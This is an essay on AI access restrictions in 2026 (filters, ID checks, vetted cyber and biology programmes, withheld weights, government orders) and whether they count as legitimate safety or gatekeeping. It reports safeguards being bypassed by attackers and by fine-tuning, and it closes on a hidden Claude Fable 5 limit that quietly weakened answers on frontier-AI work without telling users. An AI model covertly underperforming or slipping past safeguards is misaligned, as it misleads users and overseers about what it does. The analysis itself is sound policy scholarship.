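# When AI safety restrictions are seen as gatekeeping, and what that does to their legitimacy

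## Kinds of restriction on access to AI, and who decides

An access restriction is any limit that a company or government puts on who may use an AI system, for what, or in what form. In an early example from 2019, OpenAI, the American company that later made ChatGPT, released its text-writing model GPT-2 in stages, and its policy director warned that the technology could soon be used for disinformation or propaganda. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes the present system as a consolidation of that practice. In 2026 a person who wants to use a leading model may encounter a filter, a request for a passport, an application form, a model reserved for the company's own staff, or a government order restricting access.

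### Open-weight and closed models

Training an AI model produces a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine the model's output for any input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so this year's frontier models probably won't count as frontier next year.

People can use a closed model only through its owner's service, on the owner's terms. Because every request and answer passes through that service, the owner can block either one, watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see how it is used. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research with advisers from 30 countries, put open-weight models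 less than a year behind the leading closed ones and found that the gap was shrinking.

Nobody can recall published weights, because they are ordinary files and every copy keeps working even if the developer deletes the original. The developer also cannot rely on safeguards built into the model, because users can remove them by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples they choose. Developers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge before release, but Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can be enough to reverse this. Leaving the dangerous material out of the training data seems to be harder to undo.

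Opponents of restriction accept much of this. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary in favour of releasing frontier weights by default, concedes that developers may be unable to withdraw an open model if they discover a dangerous ability after release. The case for openness rests on what the same freedom lets everyone else do. A small business can inspect an open model, adapt it to its own work and run it without sending private data to the developer. By August 2025, developers had shared about 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

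### The harms in view

AI companies mostly explain their restrictions by citing the risks of biological weapons and computer attacks. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added protections to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic went further in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), writing that its model Claude Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give malicious users abilities they could not find elsewhere. OpenAI delayed a model called Astra in August 2026 after safety testing showed critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

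Modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making AI-generated sexual abuse images of children, according to Bengio and colleagues.

The size of the catastrophic risks is disputed. The AI Frontiers commentary argued in August 2025 that the best models offered bad actors negligible advantages, and that restrictions should wait for better evidence. The 2026 test results have made the first half of that claim out of date. They don't establish how many people would try to use these abilities, or how well other defences, such as controls on dangerous materials, would stop them.

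Dangerous and useful requests often look the same. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic gives both as examples of what specialists call dual use, and adds that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research. A company that sees only the text of a request will either let some attackers through or turn some honest researchers away. If it also knows who is asking, it can make somewhat fewer of these mistakes, which is the reasoning behind the more exclusive restrictions.

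### Refusals and filters

A model refuses when it declines a user's request because of its rules or training. Filters are separate, usually smaller programs that check the model's inputs and outputs, and they can block a request that the model would have answered. The AI company writes the rules for both. Anthropic, for example, trains its biology filter on a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which it revised in 2026 after consulting experts inside and outside the company.

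Refusals and filters apply to every user, but they mainly hinder people whose legitimate work is close to what is prohibited. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and OpenAI warned in November that stricter safeguards on its GPT-6.2 models may constrain some security research (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*, 2026). Axios found that many cyber defenders face high refusal rates across the frontier models. According to figures that Bengio and colleagues collected, skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past the safeguards about half the time on models released up to July 2025.

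Users can normally tell when they have been blocked, because the model declines or the service visibly routes the question to a weaker model. But they have no one to rule on the individual request. Anthropic invites feedback, which may improve the filter for later users, and professionals can apply for one of the vetted programmes described below.

### Identity checks

Filters apply to all users alike, whereas the company decides when to ask a user for proof of identity. An identity check ties an account to a real person, which makes it harder to misuse a model anonymously. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user who triggers a check must show a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic says it uses the checks to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and meet legal obligations. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the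 images.

This shuts out people who have no such document or who have one but won't hand it over. Student cards, photocopies and digital driving licences don't count. Recourse is fairly good by the standards of this field. Users get several attempts, can then write to Anthropic through a help form, and can appeal if it bans their account. Anthropic has not disclosed what share of users will face a check, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*. The company names some triggers, such as "routine platform integrity checks", but users can learn little from them about why the prompt appeared.

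### Vetted access

Vetted access is the release of a model, or of some of its abilities, only to approved people or organisations. Applicants have to identify themselves and give a good reason for access. In November 2026 Anthropic was offering one underlying model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations in security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The first version, Mythos Preview, went to about 40 organisations in the spring through Project Glasswing, because Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

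The conditions rise with the danger of the work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malicious software. Individuals may apply, including independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software. They need a paid plan and proof of identity, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days.
- **Red Team Access** covers attacks on computer systems with the owner's permission. Only organisations may apply. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with professional certificates and produce a recent report, contract or client reference. The target is two weeks, though high demand has made reviews slower.
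- **Specialized Access** covers tests on critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government and sets no target date.

A skilled researcher working alone cannot reach the upper two tiers. Biologists waited longer for access than security staff. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reports that in August 2026 professional biologists still had to use a weaker class of model while the company and the US government set up a programme for them.

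OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Daybreak, which weighs an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A purchase alone does not guarantee access to OpenAI's specialised cyber model. Individuals also need a paid plan and a hardware security key, a physical device that proves who is logging in. OpenAI applied these rules to existing members from October 2026. Members without a key keep ChatGPT but return to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

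The two companies treat rejected applicants differently. Anthropic lets them try again after seven days with stronger evidence, though it reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. In August 2026, OpenAI was telling rejected applicants that they could not retry or appeal, and that its support staff could not override or explain a result.

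One security researcher described being turned down in a thread on OpenAI's user forum titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. Anthropic had approved the researcher at once. OpenAI's system accepted the researcher's identity document but then rejected the application, while a colleague on the same team was approved after a few tries on different devices. The researcher suspected a software bug, and support said it could not explain the result. This is a single complaint, but it shows that applicants can be refused without being able to find out whether the company meant to refuse them.

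### Withholding weights or whole models

A company can also withhold a model's weights or the entire model. Companies routinely withhold the weights of their most capable models. OpenAI approved its open-weight model GPT-OSS in 2025 partly because it was less capable than the closed GPT-5, released two days later. Meta, for years the leading American advocate of open models, cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to hold back its most capable ones. The AI Frontiers commentary treats the two decisions as an unspoken consensus among the firms. Withholding weights prevents outsiders from studying, adapting or privately running the model, but they can still use it as customers.

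When a company withholds a whole model, it shuts out everyone it has not chosen, as OpenAI did when it delayed Astra in 2026. The delay was short, and by 1 September OpenAI was preparing a broad release that reserved the full hacking ability for a limited group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). The public knew about the delay because OpenAI announced it. When a company withholds a model without announcing it, outsiders may not know there is anything to ask for. Even an announced delay gives them no way to apply for access and no refusal to contest.

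### Government orders and licences

Governments can override all of these company decisions. They can order a company not to serve certain people, or pass a licensing law that bars a model's release until officials approve it. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed bills that would license only low-risk frontier models for open release. The usual aim is to keep dangerous abilities from hostile states and other adversaries, and the restrictions may exclude people by nationality rather than conduct. For example, on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, which returned at the start of July with a new filter (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

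Customers find out about such an order when the service stops. The company can negotiate or go to court, as Anthropic did in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, but a customer abroad has no obvious route of appeal. The criteria may also be secret. An executive order published that same month asks companies to give the US government access to certain models before any other partner, and a classified threshold determines which models it covers. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, a published law that sets out officials' powers to demand access to a model for evaluation. RUSI's analysts accept that some tiering of access is reasonable, but they object that outsiders cannot see who sets the tiers or on what criteria, and that people denied access have no clear recourse.

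### Protection and advantage

A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can suspend an attacker and charge everyone else for each use. A government that sees a model first can check it for dangers, and also gains a lead over other countries. RUSI points out that the companies may profit too, since being a trusted partner in Washington can help them win contracts and keep competitors out. These benefits do not show that the dangers are invented, because a restriction can reduce a real danger and still benefit whoever imposes it. But the people bound by a restriction usually cannot inspect the test results or the motives behind it. Some of them call it gatekeeping, meaning control of access that serves those who impose it more than those it is said to protect.

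## What it means for a restriction to be legitimate

A person who calls a restriction gatekeeping usually means that the company or government had no right to impose it, or misused the right it had, and not only that the restriction is inconvenient. Political theorists discuss such complaints as questions of legitimacy, a word with two senses.

An authority has normative legitimacy when its claim to impose a rule is justified, whatever people think of it. It has perceived legitimacy when people believe that it is entitled to impose the rule and that they ought to obey. Researchers can measure perceived legitimacy by asking people, but the answers don't settle whether the authority's claim is justified, since most people may be wrong.

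In both senses legitimacy concerns the right to decide, so it has to cover decisions that people dislike. Beetham (1991) writes in *The Legitimation of Power* that a legitimate authority may expect obedience even to instructions that are inconvenient or "merely stupid", though people face a real dilemma when an instruction offends their morals. Suppose an AI model's filter blocks a biologist's question. She treats the company as legitimate if she thinks the refusal is silly but accepts that the company has the right to decide which questions to block. If she accepts the refusal only because she agrees that the question was dangerous, she is following her own judgement.

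### Belief in the right to rule

Social scientists usually start with the sociologist Max Weber's account of legitimacy. People obey out of custom, for personal advantage, from affection or because they share a leader's ideals. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) argued that even all of these motives together are too unreliable to hold up a system of command, which normally also needs "the belief in legitimacy". He traced that belief to three sources: long tradition, faith in a particular leader, and confidence in legal rules. AI companies are too young to have much tradition behind them, and their published criteria, tiers and professional certificates look more like an appeal to rules.

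The American psychologist Tom Tyler developed a theory of how legitimacy affects individual behaviour. In *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, Tyler (2006) defines legitimacy as a property of an authority that leads people to believe it is "appropriate, proper, and just", so that they feel they ought to defer to it and do so voluntarily. Tyler (1990) had earlier argued in *Why People Obey the Law* that people comply more because they believe legal authorities are legitimate and generally fair than because they fear punishment.

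Tyler separates belief in a rule's legitimacy from personal morality. *Obeying the Law in America* points out that many Americans see nothing wrong with copying software or ignoring parking rules, so they have no personal moral reason to comply. A security tester who asks a model to attack a client's system, with the client's permission, is in much the same position. The tester sees nothing wrong with the request, so unless the AI company's rule against it seems legitimate, the only reason to follow the rule is fear of losing the account.

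In Tyler's account, perceived legitimacy depends heavily on procedural justice, meaning how fairly an authority makes and applies a decision. *Beyond Procedural Justice* (2012), a reply to Tyler, summarises the finding that the perceived fairness of the procedure mattered more than whether people thought the outcome fair or favourable. A later section examines how well this holds for rules about AI.

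### Beetham's three conditions

Beetham, a British political theorist, called Weber's influence on the study of legitimacy "an almost unqualified disaster". If legitimacy were only belief, rulers could acquire it through good publicity, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe would have fallen in 1989 because their public relations were poor. Beetham proposed instead that power is legitimate when people's beliefs would justify it. An observer can then compare a rule with the values of the people who live under it, without asking whether they consider it legitimate.

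Beetham's example is the British electoral system, which he argued was losing legitimacy because election results matched vote shares less and less, in a society that believed in representation. This weakness existed before the public acknowledged it.

On this account power is legitimate to the extent that it meets three conditions, and Beetham gives each kind of failure its own name.

| Condition | What it requires | Name for the failure | How an AI restriction could fail |
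|---|---|---|---|
| Legality | Those in power gain and use it according to established rules | Illegitimacy | An official orders a company to cut off customers without legal power to do so |
| Justifiability | Beliefs shared by rulers and ruled support those rules | Legitimacy deficit | A company justifies a limit by safety, but the limit mainly protects its sales |
| Consent | The ruled show their consent through actions | Delegitimation | Researchers publicly withdraw from a vetted access programme |

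Disputes about AI are mostly about justifiability, which Beetham divides into three parts. The power must come from a source that people recognise as valid, the people who hold it must have suitable qualities, and the arrangement must serve a general interest and not just the interests of the powerful. An AI company can make a good case that its staff are qualified to judge dangerous biology. The charge of gatekeeping concerns the general interest, while the complaint that nobody elected these companies concerns the source of their power, so evidence that answers one may not answer the other.

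Consent is harder to apply. Beetham counts an action as consent if society's conventions treat it as consent, even when the person acts from self-interest, so a customer who accepts a company's terms of service has arguably consented to its filters. But Beetham observes that individualist cultures expect consent to involve a choice between alternatives, so accepting the terms is weak consent if every leading model comes with similar ones. A customer abroad who loses access because of a government order has not consented to that order.

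### How organisations come to seem legitimate

Sociologists have also studied the legitimacy of companies. Most research of the last two decades, according to Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Legitimacy*, follows a definition by the sociologist Mark Suchman: a general perception that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" under a society's norms, values and beliefs. Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, distinguished three forms:

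- Pragmatic legitimacy comes from the audience's self-interest. A hospital may welcome a strict filter because it reduces the hospital's own legal risk.
- Moral legitimacy comes from approval of what the organisation does. A user may think it right to withhold help with pathogens, even at some cost to the user's own work.
- Cognitive legitimacy comes from familiarity. People understand the arrangement and take it for granted, as most of them do when an email provider filters out spam.

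A company that has the first form of legitimacy can easily mistake it for the second. Business customers may accept a restriction only because they are content with the price and the service, and may leave when either gets worse.

Deephouse and colleagues also report an older distinction between two kinds of challenge. In a performance challenge, critics accept an organisation's purpose but say it is failing to achieve it. In a value challenge, they dispute the purpose itself. When biologists complain that a filter blocks harmless questions about vaccines, the company can respond by building a more accurate filter, but that would not address the objection of critics who deny that a private company should decide who may ask about vaccines.

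### Trust, agreement and effectiveness

Researchers often don't distinguish legitimacy clearly from related concepts. The conference paper *Toward an Integrated Framework of Institutional Legitimacy* criticizes models throughout the literature for putting trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy in different places and orders.

Trusting a company means expecting it to act competently and in good faith. A user may trust Anthropic's experts to recognise a dangerous request and still deny that Anthropic should have the final word on it. The reverse is common in politics, where people who distrust the governing party mostly accept that its laws bind them. A survey that finds low trust in AI companies therefore doesn't by itself show that people reject the companies' right to set limits.

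Agreeing with a decision is different from accepting a company's right to make it. Applicants admitted to a vetted access programme have every reason to like the decision, so their approval is weak evidence that they accept the company's right to decide. We learn more from rejected applicants, who have to separate their view of the decision from their view of the company's right to make it.

A restriction is effective if it prevents the harm it targets. A filter can do this even if nobody accepts it, but rules that rely on cooperation are more easily weakened when people don't accept them. Beetham gives the example of a teacher whose pupils see no value in education, and who puts so much effort into keeping order that little teaching gets done. An AI company whose users regard its limits as illegitimate may likewise have to spend more on catching people who try to evade them. Legitimacy can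 therefore support effectiveness, but an authority can have either without the other.

### Participation, process and results

Philosophers disagree about what gives an authority normative legitimacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes theories that base it on the will of the people, the procedure behind a decision, or the decision's effects.

On the participation view, a decision binds people because they had a part in making it. In Jean-Jacques Rousseau's demanding version, laws are legitimate only if citizens take an active part in justifying them. AI companies' access rules do badly by this standard. Anthropic consulted outside experts on its biology filter, but the people the filter blocks had no vote on it.

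Process theories judge legitimacy by how the authority reached its decision. For a pure proceduralist, any result of a suitably fair democratic procedure is legitimate. The philosopher David Estlund replies that tossing a coin is fair too, so fairness alone can't explain why democratic decisions deserve special respect. Defenders answer that democracy is fair in a distinctive way, because it publicly treats citizens as equals. A company can copy parts of a fair process, such as publishing its criteria and giving reasons for refusals, without giving users that equal standing.

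On the results view, an authority's legitimacy depends on what it achieves. In Joseph Raz's version, the "service conception", an authority is normally legitimate over someone if they would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by accepting its instructions than by relying on their own judgement. For example, a student has good reason not to help anyone build a biological weapon, but may not know which technical questions would do so. If a filter can identify those questions, the student does better by accepting its refusals. A virologist who can identify them more reliably than the filter has no such reason to accept its refusals. By Raz's test, a company could therefore have authority over most of its users but not over the most expert ones, which is also an argument for vetted access.

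### Abiri on safety and authority

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) applies this body of theory to AI. He argues that AI systems already govern people, because they rank speech, filter job applicants and withhold information. He thinks it is a mistake to treat safety audits and benchmark scores as clear signs that this power is acceptable, as he says standard accounts of AI governance often do. A safety test can show that a system behaves as its developer intended, but not who gave the developer the right to decide how it should behave.

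Social media is Abiri's main evidence. The platforms gave billions of people a cheaper way to publish to a wider audience, but still faced a crisis over why a handful of companies should decide what others could see. Facebook's owner, Meta, responded by creating an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews its decisions and publishes reasons. In Abiri's view, such bodies can make the way a company moderates speech more legitimate, but they can't justify its having that power at all. The same limit applies when an AI company writes a "constitution" for its model, because no political community wrote the rules, however scrupulously the company follows them.

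An AI company could argue that its restrictions don't govern anyone. When it won't answer a question about pathogens, it is only declining to provide a service, like a chemist who refuses to sell a customer cyanide. This argument is serious, and it is strongest when the customer can go elsewhere. It weakens when a few companies own all the most capable models and restrict the same kinds of work. A scientist they all turn away loses access to a whole class of tools, and may see little difference between that and a public rule.

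Abiri distinguishes "thin" legality, which consists of public, stable and consistently applied rules, from "thick" legality, in which a political community writes the rules and people can challenge them. Thin legality helps somewhat. Abiri cites a study in which respondents in China saw even online censorship as more legitimate when it had a legal form, though signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. But companies can also publish policies and set up review boards that change little in practice, and people who notice this are likely to trust the process less than before. Abiri therefore proposes three principles:

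1. Integration: rules about AI should come from institutions that people already recognise as entitled to make them, such as legislatures, agencies, professional bodies or industry codes under a regulator's supervision.
2. Familiarity: people should be able to find the rules, understand them and predict how they will apply. Abiri suggests plain-language rulebooks, stable categories and notices that explain each important change.
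3. Contestation: people should have an accessible way to challenge a decision, an impartial second look within a published time, and a remedy if the decision was wrong.

The vetted access programmes of 2026 do best on familiarity, since Anthropic publishes its tiers and conditions. They do badly on contestation because OpenAI allowed no appeals in August, and applicants Anthropic rejects can only reapply to Anthropic. Abiri wants a reviewer that is structurally separate from the original decision-maker, with an outside body above that reviewer.

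Abiri's definition of legitimacy is a weak point in the argument. It invokes Beetham but defines legitimacy as the widespread belief that power is rightfully exercised, which is close to the view Beetham rejected. Under that definition, a ceremony that deceived everyone would succeed, which Abiri plainly doesn't want. Beetham's version supports the three principles better, because they would bring the rules closer to what people in a democracy already expect of those who hold power over them. Whether the principles would also make people accept restrictions on AI is an empirical question, and Abiri's evidence comes mostly from courts, public agencies and social media.

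### When the danger is catastrophic

This attention to recognition can seem misplaced when the possible harm is a pandemic. If a filter stops someone from building a biological weapon, the people it saves have little reason to care whether the company consulted the public first. Thomas Hobbes similarly held that protecting people's lives is enough to make a ruler legitimate.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter have asked whether undemocratic decisions could be legitimate if the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is strong enough, and the democratic process is failing to act. They had climate change and pandemics in mind. The danger from AI-assisted biological weapons could meet the first condition. It is less clear that the second is met, because company tests don't show how many attackers a given restriction would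 stop. Critics can fairly ask whether legislatures have failed to act, as the third requires, or have just been slower than the companies.

Knowing best is also different from having the right to decide. Some theories base legitimacy on superior knowledge, so that those who know best should rule. Several philosophers object that such theories confuse expertise with political authority. Raz answers that expertise may still be necessary, even if it isn't enough. Even if Raz is right, a company with the best biologists would need more than expertise to claim a general right to decide who may use its models.

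John Simmons separates whether having a state is better than having none from whether a particular state has a right to impose duties on particular people. Similarly, it may be right for somebody to block dangerous requests, but it doesn't follow that one company should write the permanent rules. The objection from catastrophe is convincing as a defence of blocking, especially when a company discovers a danger before any public body can respond, but much less convincing as a defence of the rules and procedures around it. For example, an impartial appeal for a rejected researcher needn't release anything dangerous, so the size of the threat is a poor reason for not having one.

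### Three difficult cases

Suppose a company's filter prevents a real attack, though no public body authorised the company to police biology. Under Weber's and Tyler's definitions, the filter's perceived legitimacy depends on what users believe, and they may never learn that it worked, because a prevented attack leaves little evidence. Under Beetham's definition, the filter is partly legitimate. It is lawful, customers have accepted the terms, and it serves a general interest, but the source of the company's power is doubtful. Raz's test would support the filter for users who can't judge the danger themselves, while Rousseau's would not support it at all.

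Suppose an elected legislature bars a company from publishing a model's weights when an equally capable model is already free to download. The law prevents nothing, but a pure proceduralist would still call it legitimate, and many citizens might agree simply because it is the law. Under Beetham's conditions, the law has a legitimacy deficit because it doesn't serve the interest meant to justify it, and that deficit exists even before anyone points it out. But a legislature can keep its right to make laws after making a foolish one, so proof that the restriction is useless is a strong argument for repealing it but a weaker one for breaking it.

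The hardest case is a justified restriction that most people reject. Suppose there is strong evidence that a new model would let amateurs make a dangerous pathogen, and a public agency withholds the model even though most people want it released. The restriction lacks perceived legitimacy. It has normative legitimacy on the results view, but not on a view that requires people's actual consent. On Beetham's account, it matters why people reject the restriction. If they want to prevent mass deaths but don't believe the evidence, their own values support the restriction, and better evidence or a more credible messenger might persuade them. If they believe the evidence and still prefer access, the agency has no shared belief to appeal to.

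It also matters who "most people" are. A restriction on AI binds the people who want to use the model, but it may protect many others who never will. The philosopher Christopher Wellman argues that a state may limit someone's liberty partly because doing so benefits other people. On that view, the objections of frustrated users count, but they can't decide the matter alone, because other people's lives are at risk too.

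## How to tell a safety restriction from gatekeeping

Beetham's requirement that power serve a general interest is hard to apply to AI companies, because a limit that protects the public often protects somebody's business too. Critics who call a limit gatekeeping are claiming that it serves its makers more than the public. They therefore have to compare the two benefits, and evidence that the company profits establishes only one of them.

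The charge of gatekeeping doesn't depend on the company's motive. A company may sincerely fear a danger but overestimate it, and so set a limit that mainly hampers its competitors, while one that cares only about sales may still block something it ought to block.

### Gatekeeping and two kinds of capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry influences rules or regulators to its own advantage. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account, argues that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A government can subsidise an industry, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes or fix prices. Firms lobby harder for these favours than voters do against them, because the firms gain a lot while each voter loses only a little and has few reasons to find out about it.

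Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways mostly made long hauls, on which trucks competed less. But they also allowed heavier trucks where the roads had better surfaces. Lobbying and a real concern for the roads both seem to have shaped the limits.

Elite capture occurs when the benefits of a public arrangement go to a well-placed few instead of the people they were meant for. The term comes mostly from research on development aid. For example, a village receives money for its poorest households, and the landowners on the committee steer it to their relatives.

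A company that limits its own product may be gatekeeping, but this isn't regulatory capture, because no regulator is involved. It would be regulatory capture if the company persuaded a legislature to require licences that only large firms can afford, even if honest officials enforced the law. Elite capture can occur without any lobbying over the rule, for example if a vetted access programme meant for everyone who defends computer systems gave most of its places to firms with friends at the company. The remedies also differ, since more competitors would weaken a gatekeeper but wouldn't make a programme's admissions fair.

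Critics of AI companies often use these terms loosely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company has been accused of regulatory capture for advocating regulation. That accusation is about public rules, and it needs different evidence from a complaint about what Anthropic's own models will do.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why the same rule can have sincere and self-interested supporters. Baptists in the American South wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the same ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could cite the Baptists' reasons when they voted for the ban and keep both groups happy.

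Whether the ban on Sunday alcohol sales was a good law depends on how much harm Sunday drinking did and how much of that harm the ban prevented, not on whether bootleggers profited from it. The same test applies to a safety restriction that makes a company money, though the profit is a good reason to give less weight to the company's own claims and to look for evidence from people who don't share its interest.

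Self-interested supporters often have the most influence over a rule's details. In 1977 the US Congress in effect required new coal-fired power stations to fit scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, while mining interests in the eastern states, whose coal was high in sulphur, wanted to stop power stations from switching to cleaner coal from the West. A plain limit on emissions would have let each station choose the cheaper method. Concern about pollution explains why there was a rule, but not why it required scrubbers.

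### Five tests

Since motive settles so little, it makes more sense to examine the restriction itself. Five questions are useful.

1. Is there evidence of the risk? The best evidence is a test that could have come out the other way, such as a trial comparing people who have the model with people who have only the internet. A company may have to keep dangerous details secret, but it can show them to independent evaluators.
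2. Does the limit fit the risk? A well-fitted limit stops a good share of the dangerous uses and few of the harmless ones. It is a bad sign if the limit covers the company's competitors more closely than it covers the danger.
3. Does the restrictor bind itself? If an activity is dangerous whoever does it, the company should limit its own use as well, or explain what makes its own use safer.
4. Would a rival with nothing to gain choose the same limit? This is a thought experiment about someone as well informed as the company who would not profit from the restriction. Academics, public evaluators and firms in other markets can stand in for that person.
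5. Can the people restricted see the limit and contest it? They need to know when it affects them, on what grounds, and who can correct a mistake.

The questions about evidence and fit matter most, because a limit on an imaginary danger is unjustified no matter how the company applies it. A failure on self-restraint is less conclusive. Pharmacists handle drugs that they may not sell to the public, and hardly anyone objects, because pharmacists have training and keep records. Secrecy can also accompany a real danger, but it prevents outsiders from checking the other four answers.

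### A model of restricted tiers

Economists call it foreclosure when a firm controls something its rivals need and uses that control to weaken them. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models an AI company that sells both access to its model and products built on it. Anthropic is in this position, because its programming tool Claude Code competes with tools such as Cursor that run on Claude.

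In the basic version of the model, the company can give rivals slower or less reliable service than it gives itself. Its own product wins customers, but some rivals leave and stop paying fees. The company profits only if the extra sales are worth more than the lost fees, so giving rivals bad service is most tempting when its own product has high profit margins and rivals cannot easily leave.

Besanson added restricted tiers after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to the partners in Project Glasswing in April 2026. The extension has two main variables:

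- The capability gap, τ, is (frontier capability − baseline capability) ÷ frontier capability. The baseline is the best model that every customer can use.
- The excluded share, κ, is the fraction of paying customers who cannot use the frontier model.

The company gains more from foreclosure as the gap or the excluded share grows, and gains nothing from it if either is zero. Foreclosure hurts a rival only if the rival competes with the company or one of its approved partners, its product depends on the missing capability, and it can't get an equally good model elsewhere.

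Suppose an AI company and a rival each sell a tool that finds security flaws. A tool's quality is 1.5 with the baseline model and 2.0 with the frontier model, so τ is 0.5 ÷ 2.0, or 0.25. Each tool's price is 1. Besanson's demand formula gives each tool a weight of e^(quality − price), which is 1.65 with the baseline model and 2.72 with the frontier model. It gives the option of buying neither tool a weight of 1. A tool's market share is its weight divided by the sum of the three weights.

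| Who has the frontier model | Company's share | Rival's share | Buyers who choose neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 38% | 38% | 23% |
| Both firms | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Only the company | 51% | 31% | 19% |

The excluded rival loses about a quarter of the sales it would have had under open release. It also does worse than it would if the frontier model didn't exist, even though its own tool is equally good in both cases.

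If the company has 1,000 paying customers and admits 100 of them to the frontier model, κ is 0.9 and τ × κ is 0.225. Besanson proposes 0.2 as a warning level, at which regulators should look closely if the company also competes in several markets, its customers depend on the model, and they would find it hard to switch. Admitting 200 more customers would lower the figure to 0.175.

A restriction with a high figure can still be good for society. Besanson adds one term for the damage that unrestricted release would cause and another for the fraction the restriction prevents. Suppose unrestricted release would cause expected damage of 100, and the restriction causes customers and rivals a loss of 20. The restriction is worth having if it prevents 60% of the damage, but not if it prevents only 10%. The tests of evidence and fit are meant to estimate these two terms, which are much harder to measure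 than market shares.

Besanson would presume a restricted tier to be a legitimate safety measure if the company publishes its reasons in advance, admits everyone with a comparable legitimate need (including competitors), and publishes the technical conditions for wider release. Project Glasswing scored between 0.24 and 0.38, above the warning level, but Besanson judged in April 2026 that it met all three conditions. Anthropic had stated its purpose, admitted Google and Microsoft, and committed to a broad release once it had adequate safeguards.

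The numbers are rough, and Besanson calls them illustrative. The paper sets κ for Glasswing at 0.95, although a dozen partners among more than 300,000 business customers would put it above 0.99. The proof for restricted tiers also multiplies quality by 1 + τ, which doesn't match the paper's definition of τ. More seriously, the proof omits the fees a company gives up by refusing to sell its best model to most of its customers. Those fees are central to the basic version of the model, and if the proof included them, exclusion may well cost the company more than it gains. The model is therefore better at showing how exclusion can hurt a rival than at showing that a company would want to exclude one.

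### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with visible filters for biology and cybersecurity. It also limited the model's help with developing frontier AI models, but users couldn't see when that limit took effect. Anthropic disclosed this on page 13 of the system card, a 319-page report on the model's tests and safeguards.

The company has since replaced the passage, but the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) preserved it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The limit covered work such as building the systems that train large models and designing AI chips. When Anthropic's software detected such a request, Fable still answered it, but less well. Anthropic listed three methods:

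- Prompt modification alters the request or the instructions that go with it.
- Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its output in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small part of the model, or a small addition to it, to change its behaviour.

Some accounts misdescribed the original safeguard. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that it switched users to a less capable model. This contradicts the passage that Willison preserved: "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." The software developer Jonathon Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, wrote that the limit affected 0.03% of developers. Anthropic estimated that it affected about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

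A limit that affects a small share of all traffic can still affect a large share of a few customers' work. If those organisations used Fable about as much as the average customer, the limit would have weakened roughly 30% or more of the answers they received. AI developers probably use it more than average, which would lower that percentage. Outsiders can't check the estimate, and the revised card omits it.

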